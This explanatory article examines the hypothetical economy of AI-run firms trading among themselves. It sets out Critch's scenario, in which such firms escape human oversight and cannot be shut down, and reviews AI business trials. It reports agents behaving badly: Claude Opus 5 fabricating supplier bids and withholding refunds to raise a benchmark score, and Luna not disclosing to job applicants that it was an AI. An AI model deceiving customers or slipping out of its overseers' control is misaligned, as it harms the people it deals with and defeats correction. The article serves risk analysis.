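# Self-sustaining economies of automated firms trading with each other

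## The scenario and the steps of its argument

A self-sustaining economy of automated firms is a hypothetical economy in which AI systems and robots run the companies, and the companies trade mainly with one another, make everything they use, and no longer depend on people as workers, customers or owners. The idea comes from writing on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence, where the more familiar worry is that one powerful AI system will act against the people who built it. In this scenario, the harm would come from ordinary commerce. Thousands of companies, each choosing the cheaper and faster option, could together produce an economy that no longer serves anyone. Sceptics reply that companies exist because customers want their products and owners collect their profits, and that automating the work would not by itself change either.

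### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the scenario as a story, then retells it several times with the details changed. Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, posted it on 31 March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT's release. The first version, which he labels 1a, goes as follows.

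Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies build "management assistant" software on it. The software analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and staff relations, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can hand over nearly all their work by letting the software direct staff and even settle their quarrels.

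The software spreads through almost every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives. Companies that hold back start to lose ground, so all companies face pressure to automate. The most automated companies respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively, and over time they build up a small economy of trades among themselves. In Critch's scenario, this economy begins in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything given the right materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies can operate without input from any outside company, and Critch calls the result a production web. One member then adapts the management software to do software engineering, including writing upgrades to itself. Within a few years, software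 and robots at most of the companies have replaced all the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

Up to this point people are doing well, because the companies sell them a great wealth of goods at very low prices. Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its own sector. Its actual objective is encoded in a large network of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts inside an AI system), which were tuned in the early years of the software boom towards whatever worked in business, and nobody can read the objective off those numbers. The companies now strike deals with each other so quickly that waiting for banks wastes their time, so they move to purely digital currencies. Governments then lose sight of what is happening, because their auditors used to follow payments in human currencies and, without that trail, learn little about how the companies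 produce so much so cheaply.

The boards of directors are worried and overwhelmed, and they cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts can't help, because competition law in the story relies on the consumer welfare standard, which asks whether a company's conduct leaves consumers worse off, and consumers are enjoying cheap goods. Eventually people agree that the companies have been pursuing objectives at odds with human survival. By then nobody can shut the facilities down, because they are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to appease people, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

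Critch gives the story no date, beginning it "someday". He also says little about how companies that once existed to make money for their owners come to pursue production whether or not the owners gain. Much of the dispute about the scenario is over how that change would happen.

The other versions change who does what and when. In 1b the software replaces engineers before managers. In 1c the banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, and the companies escape control even though regulators demand detailed reports. Version 1d shortens the story to little more than a year, with software organisations that trade in a new digital currency and hire human carpenters and miners until their own robots are ready. All four versions end with the same depletion. Critch takes this as a sign that the order of events matters less than the competitive pressure behind them. He uses the term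 "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to run to its end whichever participants carry out its steps.

### Where the idea came from

Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac" anticipates much of this scenario, and Critch himself notes its resemblance to his fast version. Five years after a world war, a network of automatic factories still mines its own raw materials, generates its own power and trucks consumer goods to the survivors. The survivors want to look after themselves again and fear that the factories will use up the planet's remaining resources, but they cannot get the network to stop. So they pile up tungsten, which two of the factories have run out of, and start a war between them. In the ruins they discover that a factory has been sending out metal seeds that grow into new factories. Srinivasan (2001), in *I'm Sterile—but My Robot's Not*, a Stanford student essay,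 compares the network with the self-reproducing machines that the mathematician John von Neumann was working out in the same decade. The essay also quotes Dick's suggestion that fully automated factories might come to show an instinct for survival, as living things do. Unlike Critch's companies, Dick's factories never stop delivering goods to people, even after people ask them to stop.

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an immensely advanced society, full of intricate and intelligent structures, that contains no conscious being and nobody whose welfare counts morally. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". Bostrom's concern is whether anyone is there to have experiences, so it would not apply to a world of thriving conscious machines, whereas Critch asks what happens to human beings.

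The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea its economic form and the name "ascended economy". He first used the name in May 2016 in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which discusses Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy staffed by computer copies of human minds. Alexander also drew on the philosopher Nick Land, whom he understood to mean that the economy acquires an agency of its own, though he was unsure of this reading. Alexander wrote that the economy currently needs humans "only as laborers, investors, and consumers", and that a company can gain efficiency by removing them from each role.

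Two days later he developed the idea in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor may believe in technology, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an optimising algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business-running software, and each change raises profits. Next, an algorithm-controlled investment fund replaces the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies of the same type. If every company does this, the economy still grows and still builds mines, roads and factories, and Alexander calls it "vast, incredibly efficient,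 and utterly pointless".

Alexander presented this scenario tentatively. He opened the second post with an apology for speculating, gave a simplified example of two companies trading steel for mining robots, and then argued that such loops would mostly arise by accident, since the first companies have to sell to humans. He closed by saying that he did not expect the future to look like this, because he thought a superintelligent system would emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He also did not think the result had to be fatal. In his review of Hanson's book, he allowed that people might live comfortably in enclaves on the proceeds of their investments while the machine economy continued around them. Critch, who credits Alexander with the term, adopted the idea of a network of companies but described a much darker outcome.

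### The terms of the argument

A *firm*, or *company*, is an organisation that buys inputs such as labour, materials and machines, turns them into something else, and sells the result. A *shareholder* owns part of a firm. A share usually gives its owner a claim on the profit left after the firm has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, and a vote in choosing the board of directors, who appoint the chief executive. Ownership therefore combines the right to receive money with the power to direct the firm, and a person can keep one while losing the other. This has happened to Critch's board members, who still hold their seats but no longer know what the companies are doing.

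An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as browsing, negotiating or paying, with limited human direction. Critch's management software starts as an adviser and becomes an agent once managers let it instruct the staff. An *automated firm* is a company in which AI systems and robots do the work and make the routine decisions, whoever owns it. A fully automated battery maker could belong to a family, a pension fund or, as in Alexander's story, another piece of software.

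Economists divide purchases into *intermediate demand* and *final demand*. Intermediate purchases go into making other goods, as when a battery maker buys lithium and a carmaker buys the battery. Final purchases are for household consumption, government use, investment or export. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, adds up final demand and subtracts imports.

Investment counts as final demand even when no person ever enjoys the thing bought. A parent's purchase of an electric car is consumption and a haulage company's purchase of an electric truck is investment, but both add to GDP. The batteries in both vehicles are intermediate goods. When Alexander's battery maker switches from cars to trucks, the national accounts therefore show nothing unusual, and GDP could keep growing in an economy of machines buying machines for as long as it kept building. To find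 out whether people still benefited, a statistician would have to look at consumption separately, and might also want to examine government purchases, which include both schools and missiles.

An AI system is *aligned* when it tries to do what the people it acts for want, and *misaligned* when it tries to do something else. For example, a program whose training rewarded high output would be misaligned if it kept raising output after its owners had asked for less. Alignment depends on whom the system acts for, so software that carries out the wishes of a battery maker's board is aligned with that board but may not protect the people who live downstream of the factory. Writers disagree over whether alignment is a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree. If it is a matter of degree, a system can be mostly aligned, and small shortfalls may build up over millions of decisions.

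A *multipolar* future has many powerful AI systems or owners and no single dominant one, while a *unipolar* future has a single dominant power. The production web is a multipolar story because it needs companies that trade and compete. Critch thinks a single power could also cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, but he considers this more likely with many powers, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest.

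### The six steps

Critch and Alexander both tell stories, and readers can miss a weak point in a story. The scenario is easier to judge as a chain of six claims.

1. **Firms can run without human workers and managers.** Software and robots can do the physical work, the selling and the routine decisions, and can do them cheaply enough that companies prefer them. In the production web this covers everything from the first management assistant to the last retirement package.

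2. **A group of such firms can make all it uses.** This group would be *physically closed*: its members together would make every input they use up, including their own machines. Mines, power stations, chip plants and repair shops would all have to be inside, or the group would still depend on somebody else.

3. **The group can go on trading without human customers.** It would then be *commercially closed*, with sales that go only, or nearly only, from one member to another. Purchases by automated firms would have to be large enough, and go on long enough, to replace what households and governments buy today.

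4. **Human owners can lose their hold on the firms.** People may still have legal title to the shares and yet be unable to understand the firms, direct them, collect from them or close them down.

5. **None of this needs a misaligned system.** Each AI system can do what its own firm asks of it, and the whole can still go somewhere that none of the owners wanted.

6. **Competition pushes firms into it and nobody stops them.** A firm that keeps slower human managers or spends money on human purposes loses to one that does neither, and no government, court or agreement among owners breaks the pattern.

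Steps 1 and 2 are engineering claims that depend on what machines can do, how reliably and at what cost, and on whether a set of factories can replace every part that wears out. People can gather direct evidence on them by letting an AI agent run a business, or by counting the inputs that an automated plant still buys from outside. Step 3 is an economic claim about where spending comes from and what a firm would do with its earnings if no household wanted its product. Step 4 is a political and legal claim, because ownership has force only while courts and police back it and owners know enough to give meaningful orders.

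Step 5 is harder to classify. It is partly an economic claim, that decisions which suit each firm can add up to a result that suits no one. It also depends on what "alignment" means, since a person who treats alignment as all or nothing will call some systems misaligned that another person would call nearly aligned. Step 6 combines the economic claim that competition rewards firms that drop human purposes with the political claim that nobody intervenes. The economic claim can be true even if the political one is false, because markets push firms towards many things that laws forbid and, in many cases, successfully prevent.

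The harm could occur without every step. Dick's factories meet the first two steps but not the third, because they keep delivering to people, and they still threaten to strip the planet of resources. Without step 2, people would keep bargaining power, because whoever controls a mineral or repair the firms need can ask for something in return. Without step 5, the scenario would still be dangerous, but it would be the better-known problem of misaligned AI, spread over many companies, and the natural remedy would be to align individual systems. Critch argues that aligning individual systems may not be enough.

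Step 4 has the most influence on how the story ends. Alexander's enclaves are possible in an economy that needs no human workers or customers, as long as the investments keep paying out and the machine economy leaves the enclaves alone. In Critch's version, the companies still have boards, but nobody can make the companies stop, and the land and water go to production. The two endings involve nearly the same technology but differ in whether people can still enforce any obligation on the companies, which better robots would not settle.

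## What counts as an automated firm, and how AI-run businesses have done

Step 1 of the argument requires firms that run without human workers or managers. Companies have long automated parts of their business and usually left the rest to people, so a claim that a firm "runs itself" may refer to only some parts of it.

### Four things a firm can automate

*Labour* is the work of making, moving and selling things, such as welding a frame, filling a shelf or greeting a customer. *Management* means deciding who does that work, setting rules for it and noticing when it goes wrong. *Purchasing and sales* covers dealings with outsiders, such as finding suppliers, haggling, placing orders and setting prices. The *investment decision* means choosing what business to be in, how much money to put into it and whether to close it down.

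A trading algorithm automates purchasing and sales. It trades shares without anyone approving the individual orders, but people write the program, decide how much money it may risk, and switch it off when losses mount. A highly automated factory has automated labour and little else. Its machines may cut, weld and pack with nobody on the floor, but people in an office negotiate with suppliers, plan production and decide whether to build a second plant. A shop with an AI manager and human assistants has automated management and most of its purchasing and sales, but the assistants still do the physical work.

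The production web needs all four. Alexander's battery maker also loses its people one role at a time, with the human investors going last. As long as people make the investment decision, a firm that has automated everything else still depends on somebody wanting it to exist. Most trials of AI-run businesses have tested management, purchasing and sales, while people have done the physical work and provided the money.

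### Project Vend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, ran one of the best-documented trials of an AI-run business, a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the first phase lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

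Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach the outside world. Purchasing in this phase was partly simulated, although the goods and customers were real.

Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within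 days. One afternoon it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what had set this off.

Claudius did better in the second phase. Anthropic moved it to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The business grew to two sites in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. By the time Anthropic published its report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), in December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools.

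Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedure. Staff made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which led to higher prices, longer waits and fewer promises it could not keep. A second agent acting as chief executive, which the staff named Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. In one message it set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and miscalculated the remainder by more than $60. Some nights the two agents messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic noted that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, since both ran on the same model.

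People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves in this phase. They also approved purchases, because Anthropic had deliberately given Claudius no access to payment interfaces, and they stepped in when the agents made mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign for 400 pounds of onions until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive agent, one of them talked Claudius into announcing that a human colleague had won the actual job, and the project's overseers had to reverse the decision.

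The customers in all these cases were Anthropic's own staff, who eventually grew tired of tricking the shop. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters run the trial in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a description of how the reporters "systematically manipulated the bot" until it gave away its whole stock.

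### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs had tested the same business in simulation before trying it with a real fridge. In this benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, the agent had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees over a run of more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that these models process. Petersson (2025), one of Andon Labs' two founders, reported in *Vending-Bench* that the best models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs. But every model also had runs that failed. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and others drifted into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the point at which a model's working memory filled up, so giving the agents more memory would probably not have been enough to fix the problem.

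The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. The run stops early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, swap the goods after agreeing to a deal or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs averages five runs for each model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Astra's lead is clear, but the margins of error for the two Claude models overlap, so their order is uncertain.

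Andon Labs also estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 over the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The best model earns about a quarter of that. The estimate is for a good strategy, though, and a real person with other things to do might not reach it.

Nobody helps the agent during a run, and it needs no help because the simulation removes the jobs that people did in Project Vend. The agent stocks the machine with a software command, and sales depend on the weekday, season, weather and price. The benchmark tests management, purchasing and sales under fairly hard conditions. It does not test labour or the ability to choose a business, since Andon Labs has already chosen one.

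An agent may also earn a high score partly through dishonest conduct. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic links this conduct to the $11,182 score and to a contest between several agents, but Andon Labs lists that figure for the solo test and runs the contest as a separate benchmark. Whichever test it was, withholding refunds raises a score that counts only the final bank balance.

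### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as in effect the shop's chief executive, since it decides what to sell and at what price. Luna also interviewed job applicants and did not always tell them it was an AI. It found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review.

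People do most of the shop's physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. Their contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and promises that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs also obtained the permits and handles wages when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

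After five months the results were poor. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German trade publication etailment, reported that just over $60,000 of the budget remained and that the shop had taken in about $20,000. The AI had cost about the same amount, which Andon Labs owes to Anthropic. Luna had calculated early on that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, but its takings work out at about $130 a day. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, close to the whole fall in the budget. Andon Labs may therefore be recording wages and the AI bill elsewhere in its accounts, and the true loss may be larger than the fall in the budget.

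Some of Luna's decisions hurt sales. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and it priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the book normally sells for $25. But the shop has had only five months to find customers, and new boutiques often lose money under human managers too. Andon Labs also did not give a human manager the same budget and an equivalent site for comparison. Luna has not yet made the shop profitable, but the losses are weak evidence about whether a person would have.

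Luna's record as an employer is mixed. Staff found it friendly and generous with days off, and it let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Etailment, citing Spiegel, also reported that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for it themselves. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) noted in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna did so only after a reminder of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs is the legal employer, so the dismissal presumably needed its consent too.

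Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona. Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. It then ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. It suggested using the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. Willison (2026) recounted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put Mona's worst purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

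About two weeks after Mona took over the café, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But Andon Labs admitted that its vending machines, shop, café and radio stations were still losing money, according to a Russian news report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026). These projects all run on Pion, the company's internal software, which it opened to outside users through a waiting list in September. With Pion, a person sets the general direction, and agents with access to email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts carry on from there.

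### Firms that claim to have no employees

Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human "decision-makers". Journalists who visited the shop and talked to its staff agree that Luna chooses the products, sets the prices and plans the shifts. They also found that the shop has human attendants and a human legal employer, and that the founders step in when the law requires it. The claim therefore holds for most day-to-day decisions but not for the company as a whole, though Petersson does not claim that the business has no workers.

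Other founders offer less that an outsider can check. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that has also backed Andon Labs, hosts a page for Light Anchor, a company that runs online shops with AI agents. The founders say there that their agents test advertisements, negotiate with suppliers, handle customer tickets and record every decision in a central log, which they argue will let them understand customers "better than any human team can". They give no sales or profit figures, and they don't claim to have no employees. They also ask readers to buy from one of their shops with a discount code, so the founders still do at least some of the selling.

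Anyone testing a claim that a firm is automated could start with its payroll and contractors, since a firm with no employees may still pay a warehouse, an accountant and a delivery company. They could then ask who holds the bank account and who answers when an order goes wrong. An online shop can look almost empty of people because the people who pack and deliver its goods work for other firms. This matters for step 1, because outsourcing moves the labour to another firm without removing the need for people to do it.

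### What nobody can learn from these trials

The fridge, gift shop and café in these trials are tiny businesses with few suppliers and short planning horizons, and their mistakes cost little. None of the trials described here put an agent in charge of anything on the scale of a chip plant or a mine, which has none of these advantages and where a wrong order could cost millions.

These businesses also depend on the human economy around them. Luna's landlord, painters and card payments all come from that economy, and an employee told reporters that much of the stock comes from Amazon. Andon Labs covers the losses. A shop like this can survive bad management for months because its sponsor is paying for an experiment and does not need a return. Barmann (2026), a journalist at the news site SFist, took a harsher view in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writing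 that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs, though he conceded that his own article was adding to the publicity.

Publicity gives Andon Labs a reason to present its agents well. It designs the benchmark, runs the shops and now offers the platform to others. Anthropic also reported on its own model, but both companies have published embarrassing failures in detail. Still, the agents did worst when outsiders tested them, as in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where customers had good reason to cheat and no loyalty to the project.

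In nearly every trial, somebody caught mistakes such as the onion contract, the eggs or the labour-law breach before they did much damage, so it is hard to tell how often an agent would have ruined the business if nobody had been watching.

### Fast progress or a long last stretch

The strongest argument for expecting fast progress is that nobody has tried very hard yet. Anthropic used general-purpose models, added a customer database and a few checklists, and within months a shop that had lost money was mostly turning a profit. Companies could go much further by training models directly on business decisions, with profit as the reward. Results on Vending-Bench 2 also suggest fast progress. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averages $8,018, and GPT-6 Astra, released that September, earns nearly twice as much. A fix that works in one shop can also be copied to a thousand others the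 same day. Anthropic added that an AI manager does not have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, because in some cases it only has to match a person at a lower cost.

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores on its benchmark, and the line rises by $822 a month. At that pace, the best model would need almost five more years to reach the $63,000 estimated for a skilled human. The pace could easily change, though, and a model trained specifically for the job might score well above the line.

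Even a much better agent would occasionally make serious mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 200 business decisions a day, and one in a thousand is a serious mistake that it can't fix by itself. Somebody would have to rescue the business about every five days. If the agent were a hundred times more reliable, that would fall to about once every sixteen months. One person could then look after hundreds of shops, and most managers would lose their jobs, but each firm would still need somebody with the knowledge and authority to step in. A second agent may be a poor substitute, because agents that run on the same model tend to miss the same things, as Anthropic found with Claudius and the agent that acted as its chief executive.

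Physical work is also hard to automate. People fill Luna's shelves, and replacing them would take a robot that can open boxes, clean up a broken jar and help a confused customer for less than their wages. Step 1 holds in full only if these least predictable jobs are automated too, and the last tenth of a company's work may be the most expensive to automate.

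## Whether production can close on itself without human labour

Luna can run a gift shop without anyone approving each order, but it can't make a shelf, a light bulb or the chips it runs on. Step 2 of the argument requires a group of automated firms that makes all of these things and the machines that make them. No such group exists. The evidence on whether one could exist is mostly calculations from government statistics and engineers' knowledge of which jobs still need human hands.

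### Two companies and a loop

Alexander gave a minimal example on Slate Star Codex in 2016. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. If each sells to the other, they could fill the universe with steel and robots even if nobody else wanted either. He gave no quantities, but whether the loop works depends on them.

Suppose a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build, and producing a tonne of steel wears out a tenth of a robot. Replacing that tenth takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. A fifth of the steel therefore goes to replacing worn-out robots, and the companies can use the other four-fifths to expand.

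Suppose a robot wears out in one period, which is also the time it takes to turn a batch of steel into robots. The companies start with 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel. In the first period, the robots produce 1,000 tonnes of steel before they wear out, and the original 100 tonnes become 50 new robots. In the second, those 50 robots produce 500 tonnes, and the 1,000 tonnes become 500 robots. The companies now have 500 robots and 500 tonnes of steel, five times what they started with. Growth is uneven because they started with too little steel for each robot. With about 4.5 tonnes per robot, both would grow by the same factor every period, the square root of 5, or about 2.24. After ten periods, the companies would have more than 3,000 times as much of both.

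Now suppose a robot takes 12 tonnes of steel. Producing a tonne still wears out a tenth of a robot, but replacing that tenth takes 1.2 tonnes. Even with the best possible mix of robots and steel, the companies lose about 9% of their stocks every period. Better management or cheaper loans can't stop the decline, because the companies use more steel than they make. In this example, they can maintain their stocks only if a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel or less.

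Alexander admitted that the real economy is vastly more complicated, and that he couldn't judge whether a whole economy's worth of goods could form such a loop. His example also leaves out some things any real loop would need, such as energy. The economist Murphy (2016), in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, objected that the loop works only if nobody owns the iron ore or one of the two companies does. If other people own the mines, they can charge for the ore or refuse to sell it.

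If the mine owners took half the steel, the growth factor would fall from 2.24 to about 1.58. The loop could still replace itself if they took up to 80%. A commenter asked Murphy why efficient robot companies couldn't earn enough to buy the mines. The arithmetic is consistent with this, provided that the owners want what the companies sell. Murphy replied, in effect, that the robots would belong to somebody too, so they would act for themselves only if an owner chose to release them.

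### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to handle many goods at once. An input-output table lists what each industry uses up to make its product. The table below adds electricity to Alexander's loop, with invented quantities.

| Used up in making | 1 tonne of steel | 1 robot | 1 MWh of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
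| Steel (tonnes) | 0 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Robots | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Electricity (MWh) | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |

Each column lists the inputs needed to make one good. A robot, for example, takes 2 tonnes of steel and 4 megawatt-hours of electricity. Each row shows where a good is used. Government tables have the same layout, but they cover hundreds of industries and use dollars instead of tonnes.

Whether this group of industries can keep itself going depends on how their recipes feed into one another. Making steel uses electricity, generating electricity uses steel to repair the power station, and making that steel uses more robots and more electricity. In 1949 David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a test that accounts for the whole chain. It uses the table as a matrix A and the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The economy can replace everything it uses up and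 have some of every good left over only if the determinants of the top-left blocks of I − A, from the smallest to the largest, are all positive. In other words, making one unit of any good must use up less than one unit of that good, counting what its suppliers use, what their suppliers use, and so on.

To test the two-company loop, multiply the tonnes of steel in a robot by the number of robots worn out per tonne of steel made, and subtract the result from 1. The loop can sustain itself if the answer is positive. At 2 tonnes per robot the answer is 0.8, so the loop survives, while at 12 tonnes it is −0.2 and the loop fails. The economy in the table with electricity also passes, because its three determinants (1, 0.8 and about 0.7) are all positive.

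Von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could expand. It grows fastest with the one mix of goods for which production uses up the same fraction of every good, provided it reinvests everything that remains. In the two-company loop that fraction is about 0.447, so the growth factor is 1 divided by 0.447, or 2.24. Adding electricity raises the fraction to about 0.564 and cuts the growth factor to about 1.77, although the steel and robot companies work exactly as before. Von Neumann's own model also allowed several ways of making the same good and selected the combination that grew fastest. No economy that uses those methods can sustain faster growth, however well people run it.

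In von Neumann's model, people appear mainly through the food and clothing that workers consume, which count as inputs to production, much like the coal that a furnace burns. In 1960, the economist Piero Sraffa called goods of this sort *basic*, meaning that they go into the making of every other good, directly or through a chain of suppliers. Steel is basic in the table above, but a yacht isn't, because nobody needs a yacht to make anything else. An economy that stopped building yachts could still produce as much steel.

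In an economy that depends on human workers, bread is a basic good because every industry needs workers and workers need to eat. If robots did all the work, bread, homes, schools and hospitals would become non-basic, as yachts already are. The economy could still produce them, but other industries could keep running without them.

### A chip from outside

Suppose now that every mining robot needs one computer chip, which only an outside company makes. The steel and robot companies no longer make everything they use up. They have to pay for the chips with something that the chipmaker or one of its trading partners wants.

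If a chip costs the equivalent of 1 tonne of steel, a robot effectively costs 3 tonnes and the growth factor falls to about 1.83. At 8 tonnes per chip, a robot costs 10 tonnes and the loop only just replaces itself. The chipmaker can therefore charge nearly 8 tonnes per chip, even if the chip weighs a few grams and costs almost nothing to make.

Growth can also stop when chips are cheap, if outsiders don't want much steel. Suppose a chip costs 1 tonne of steel and outsiders will take 10,000 tonnes per period at that price. The pair can then buy 10,000 chips, build 10,000 robots and produce 100,000 tonnes of steel. It uses 20,000 tonnes for the next robots, sells 10,000 for chips and has no use for the other 70,000. It can't grow further until outsiders buy more steel or it learns to make chips itself. Stockpiling chips would only delay this.

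Real firms depend on outside suppliers for thousands of goods. A group of automated firms could buy chips from outside for decades and employ nobody, but it wouldn't be physically closed, and it would have to keep supplying something that outsiders wanted. Whether those outsiders would have to be people depends on who else is buying.

### What happens with US data

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the US economy. He gives the details in the first part of a series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), and a shorter account for general readers in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026).

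He began with the US Bureau of Economic Analysis tables for 2017, which record how many dollars' worth of each commodity every industry used up that year. Dividing those purchases by the industry's output gives the inputs used per dollar of output, such as the cents' worth of steel and electricity per dollar of cars. The detailed calculation covers 398 industries.

In Alexander's loop a robot wears out within one period, so the recipe covers the machine as well. A real blast furnace lasts for decades, and a growing steel industry has to build new furnaces long before the old ones fail. Binder therefore added the buildings and equipment that each industry holds per dollar of output, what they consist of, and how fast they wear out. He also added public roads, water systems and power utilities, which raised the total from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The output of every industry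 then has to cover four uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + household consumption

In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gKx + c, where x lists the outputs, A contains the input recipes, D is the yearly replacement of capital, K is the capital needed per dollar of output, g is the growth rate and c is household consumption. Binder left out foreign trade. The maximum growth rate is the largest possible g when c is zero.

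An industry's growth rate depends heavily on how much capital it needs to produce a dollar of output. Suppose a single industry uses up 40 cents of inputs for each dollar of yearly output and needs $1 of capital, of which 10 cents' worth wears out every year. That leaves 50 cents for new capital, so the industry can grow at 50% a year and double in about 17 months. If it needed $2 of capital, replacement would take 20 cents, and the remaining 40 cents would increase its capital by only 20% a year.

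Binder found that if labour cost nothing, the US economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year with its plants running their present hours, doubling in about 1.1 years. With every plant staffed around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, it would double in about ten months. The present economy takes decades to double, which Binder attributes to a shortage of workers. Extra factories are of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing what has worn out.

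### Robots and computing

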